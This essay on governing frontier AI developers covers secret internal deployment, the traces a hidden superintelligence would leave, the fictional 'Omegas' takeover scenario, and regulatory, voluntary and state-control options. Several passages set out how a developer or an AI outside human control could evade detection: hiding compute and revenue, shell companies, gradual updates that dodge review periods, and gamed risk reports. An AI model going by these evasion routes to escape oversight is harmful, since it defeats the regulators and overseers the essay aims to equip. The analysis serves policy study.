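Product safety laws usually apply once a company starts selling something, but a developer can profit from its best model without selling it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most expensive employees, so a system that can replace them may be worth more to the company than to its customers. Keeping the system off the market also stops rivals from studying it.

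Developers have already held models back for months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Such delays are partly for safety testing, so they aren't necessarily sinister. But if AI tripled the pace of research, six months inside the company would bring eighteen months of ordinary progress.

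The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that developers often use versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Users complain about a product on sale, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but none of them can examine an internal system. Regulators can't easily make up for this, because they get information mainly by questioning companies, and they need information to know which company to question.

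### What would still show

A secret system still needs chips and electricity. If it ran on 100,000 AI chips, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, it would use 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 115,000 American homes. The electricity company and the chips' supplier would both know about it, and anyone with satellite photographs could find the building.

Governments would not know whether a data centre's chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to design the AI's successor. Electricity use wouldn't reveal better software either, because the improvement doesn't require more power. In the earlier example with *r* at 1.5, the software became 64 times as efficient in about 14 months on the same chips.

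Bollinger and colleagues rated the traces that an AI outside human control might leave. Outsiders can easily find purchasing records and regulatory filings, but these are only moderately informative. Network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models would be more useful, and those companies are best placed to see it. A system that runs entirely on its owner's machines leaves much less for anyone else to find. Bollinger and colleagues think monitoring from public sources is worth building but can't detect a loss of control in real time by itself.

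A listed company also has to publish accounts every quarter. It must report some events within four business days, such as the departure of its chief executive, but a sudden improvement in its AI is not one of them. OpenAI, which is unlisted, doesn't have to do either.

The Omegas would have left plenty of traces:

| Trace | Who would see it | What the Omegas left |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and power | Amazon, later builders and electricity companies | Cloud bills of nearly $500,000 a day by the first Sunday, then a chain of large data centres |
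| Chips | Suppliers and rivals | Equipment for the data centres, then far better hardware of their own |
| Revenue | Banks, card companies and tax offices | Over $100 million a day from films after three months |
| Staff | Colleagues, families and recruiters | A team that no longer needs its budget, and engineers who receive remarkable research from colleagues they never meet |
| Filings | Investors and regulators | Very little, since most of the companies are private |

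Amazon had the best chance of noticing during the first weekend. It ran both the website that paid the Omegas and the computers they rented, so it could have matched the accounts. Later, the Omegas were making $100 million a day from episodes priced at 49 cents, which meant about 200 million sales a day. A tax office could have asked who owned the company and who had made the films. Shell companies would have slowed that inquiry, especially because the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners in March 2025.

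The Omegas could plausibly have hidden for some weeks, but probably not for years. An unexplained $36 billion a year is reason enough for a tax investigation, even if nobody suspects a superintelligence. A well-known developer could hide a superintelligence more easily. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and it had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, so few people would have been suspicious if its revenue and spending had risen faster.

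### What authorities can demand

Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills, and found that courts could usually interpret "deploy" to include use inside the company. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four of them:

| Measure | Status | Duties that cover internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Fines for makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | A safety framework and reports of serious incidents | A detailed report is due only when a model goes on the market |
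| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Quarterly summaries of risk, incident reports within 15 days | The state gets no underlying test data |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Quarterly summaries, incident reports within 72 hours | Developers must register themselves but not their internal systems |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A bill from September 2025 | Regulators could demand code and model weights | Penalties apply only after outside release |

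The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both state laws cover models used "extensively" within a company, but neither defines the word. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, but New York's does not.

The European Commission has the broadest powers of these authorities. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model and tell the developer to withdraw it from the European market. A withdrawal order would have no effect if the developer had never sold the model there. The AI Act also appears to cover systems that companies put into service for their own use, but a Californian company using a secret system in California could argue that it had not put the system into service in Europe.

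The fines are small for a fast-growing company. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue from the previous year. For Anthropic in 2026, that would have been about $138 million, or 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about eight minutes at that rate. Many of SB 53's duties also apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so an unknown company could become enormously rich before those duties applied to it.

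The federal government's compulsory measures mostly concern exports. It restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s slump, Anthropic’s listing turn spotlight on Big AI’s need* reports that in November the Commerce Department began requiring licences to send advanced chips either to data centres that sell remote computing to China or to several countries it considered likely to pass chips on. These rules limit who can use the technology abroad, but they don't require a developer to tell officials what it is doing with its own system at home.

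Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. A model's abilities depend partly on the software around it and the computing power behind it, so a definition based on the model soon goes out of date. Company-wide duties would also cover a system the company never sells, though a small team like the Omegas might still escape them.

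### Voluntary arrangements

The US government has relied mainly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation through independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December, the companies agreed that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, each should also have minimum controls in place, and an independent committee of its board should have met to review compliance (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

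This could help the owners, because an auditor might tell the board things that managers would rather withhold. But the company hires the auditor, and it doesn't break any law if it misses a deadline.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that it has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It will also review how agencies learn of AI failures, which is the right question to ask about a system its developer hasn't disclosed. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reports that Trump hasn't specified the group's powers. Clayton opposes a pause and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI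 Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws are most useful after someone has suffered a loss, and a developer that is secretly gaining power may not cause its customers any.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would be independent of government, turn the companies' public promises into practical benchmarks and help developers test models before release. Meta objects that each company should answer for its own products. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea.

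*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business under the supervision of a federal agency. Without compulsory membership, an AI authority would have little power over a developer that was far ahead, because that developer would lose the most by submitting to it and would need the other developers least.

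### OpenAI's proposed limit

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November to limit how far AI may exceed people also depends on agreement among developers. To pass the first threshold, a company would have to show that people can still monitor what its models do. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposal does not specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not comply. The proposal also gives governments no specific role.

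OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text. It depends on how the developer splits up the text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another developer splits the word in two and its model gives each half a probability of 1 in 4, the perplexity is only 4, although both models are equally good at predicting the word. Developers could agree on a common unit, but perplexity would still miss gains from letting a model reason for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges both problems, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which adds that outsiders can't verify the company's figures.

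The owners of a leading developer would have to forgo profitable improvements. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Without an outside enforcer, though, the company's managers would decide whether going further would surrender that control, and they could change their minds.

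### Amodei's waiting period

In a proposal published a few hours earlier, Amodei called for a law. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the plan, a developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading developer, with access similar to an employee's. For its first 60 to 90 days, a much more capable model could not help develop later frontier models, except through safety work.

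Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day version on itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (quoted in Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*).

In the feedback model with *r* at 1.5, the tenth doubling of software efficiency takes two weeks. If every doubling counted as a new model and research stopped for 90 days each time, the tenth would take about three and a half months, and no doubling could take less than 90 days. In practice the older model could keep working during the wait, so the delay would be smaller.

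A developer might avoid the wait by improving its system slightly every day, so that no version was much more capable than the one before. Kwon and Casper find a similar weakness in existing laws, which don't clearly define what changes to an internal system require a new assessment. To catch gradual improvements, regulators would have to compare each version with the last one they had approved rather than with the previous day's version.

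Under the plan, the owners would have to share the company's secrets with outsiders and keep their best model off most AI research for two or three months, though the wait itself wouldn't stop the model from serving customers. The leader would stay ahead if every developer had to wait. But Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so two to four 90-day waits could erase even a lead of that size if Chinese developers carried on. He therefore also wants tighter controls on chip exports. Minority shareholders might gain from the plan, since evaluators could discover what managers had hidden from them, but only if someone passed the findings on to them.

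In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that it can be enforced effectively. He thinks a company could game its risk reports, and he accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for California's law and using another for its real decisions. He also reports that evaluators already working inside developers have less access than the companies promised.

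Others think slowing down is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligence. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would build superintelligence first.

### If the state took control

A government could also take control of the developer, either by nationalising it or by leaving the shares with their owners and directing the company through contracts, licences or board seats.

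One argument for state control is that citizens can vote a government out and courts can overrule it, whereas nobody elected a developer's founders. A government can also tax the system's earnings for everyone's benefit, and it could merge competing projects to remove the pressure to hurry. If a company were about to become more powerful than the state, a government takeover might be the only way left to stop it.

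The opposing worry is that if officials controlled the system, no stronger institution could restrain them, because the state already has the army, the police and the power to tax. A chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would at least have to get round the government. Saanya Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* warns that AI might work very efficiently for institutions that already have coercive power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei has described both authoritarian governments and AI companies as dangers. Stix and colleagues add that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain after a partial nationalisation, because a few insiders would still have a system that nobody else could examine.

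Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large developers to write the rules in their own favour.

However, a licensing agency seems considerably safer than a ministry with its own superintelligence, as long as developers don't deceive the agency. An official who can only block a system can't order it to win an election or design a weapon, while one who runs it can do so without bargaining with anyone. A licensing official could still demand favours in return for approval, so he would need to give public reasons for his decisions, and companies would need a right of appeal.

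Nationalisation would end the owners' control of the company even if the system remained perfectly obedient. In the United States they could expect compensation, but the sum would be large. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion when it listed, well over a third of what the federal government collects in a year. A president might act first and argue about the law and the price later. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later and he returned them, but whoever controlled a superintelligence could do a great deal with it in that time.

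### Official time and machine time

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Davidson and Houlden think it fairly likely that AI will triple the pace of AI progress. The table shows how much progress, measured at the ordinary pace, would then happen during several official procedures.

| Procedure | Time | Progress at three times the usual pace |
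|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | 72 hours | 9 days |
| California incident report | 15 days | 6 weeks |
| Quarterly summary of internal use | 3 months | 9 months |
| Super Intelligence Force's first report | 120 days | 1 year |
| New York's law, from signature to effect | about 1 year | 3 years |
| EU AI Act, from entry into force to fines for general-purpose models | 2 years | 6 years |

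A fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense could be over before even the 72-hour report was due. A moderate takeoff would last months or years, so officials could receive several reports and use their existing powers, but a new law might still come too late.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency, as Truman did, and officials could have a data centre's electricity cut off within hours. But they would need to know about the emergency first. Deadlines for reporting incidents start only when the developer realises that something has happened, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own agents. If a system obeys its managers and earns money legally, there may be no incident to report.

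The Omegas needed years to take over the world, so even the European timetable might have been fast enough if officials had known about their AI on the first Monday. Amodei's plan would give officials a chance to find out, because it would require developers to assess a new frontier model when they began using it internally, before it had earned any money. For officials to find out in time, the assessment would also have to reach the regulator within days, and the Omegas would have had to be honest about what they had built.
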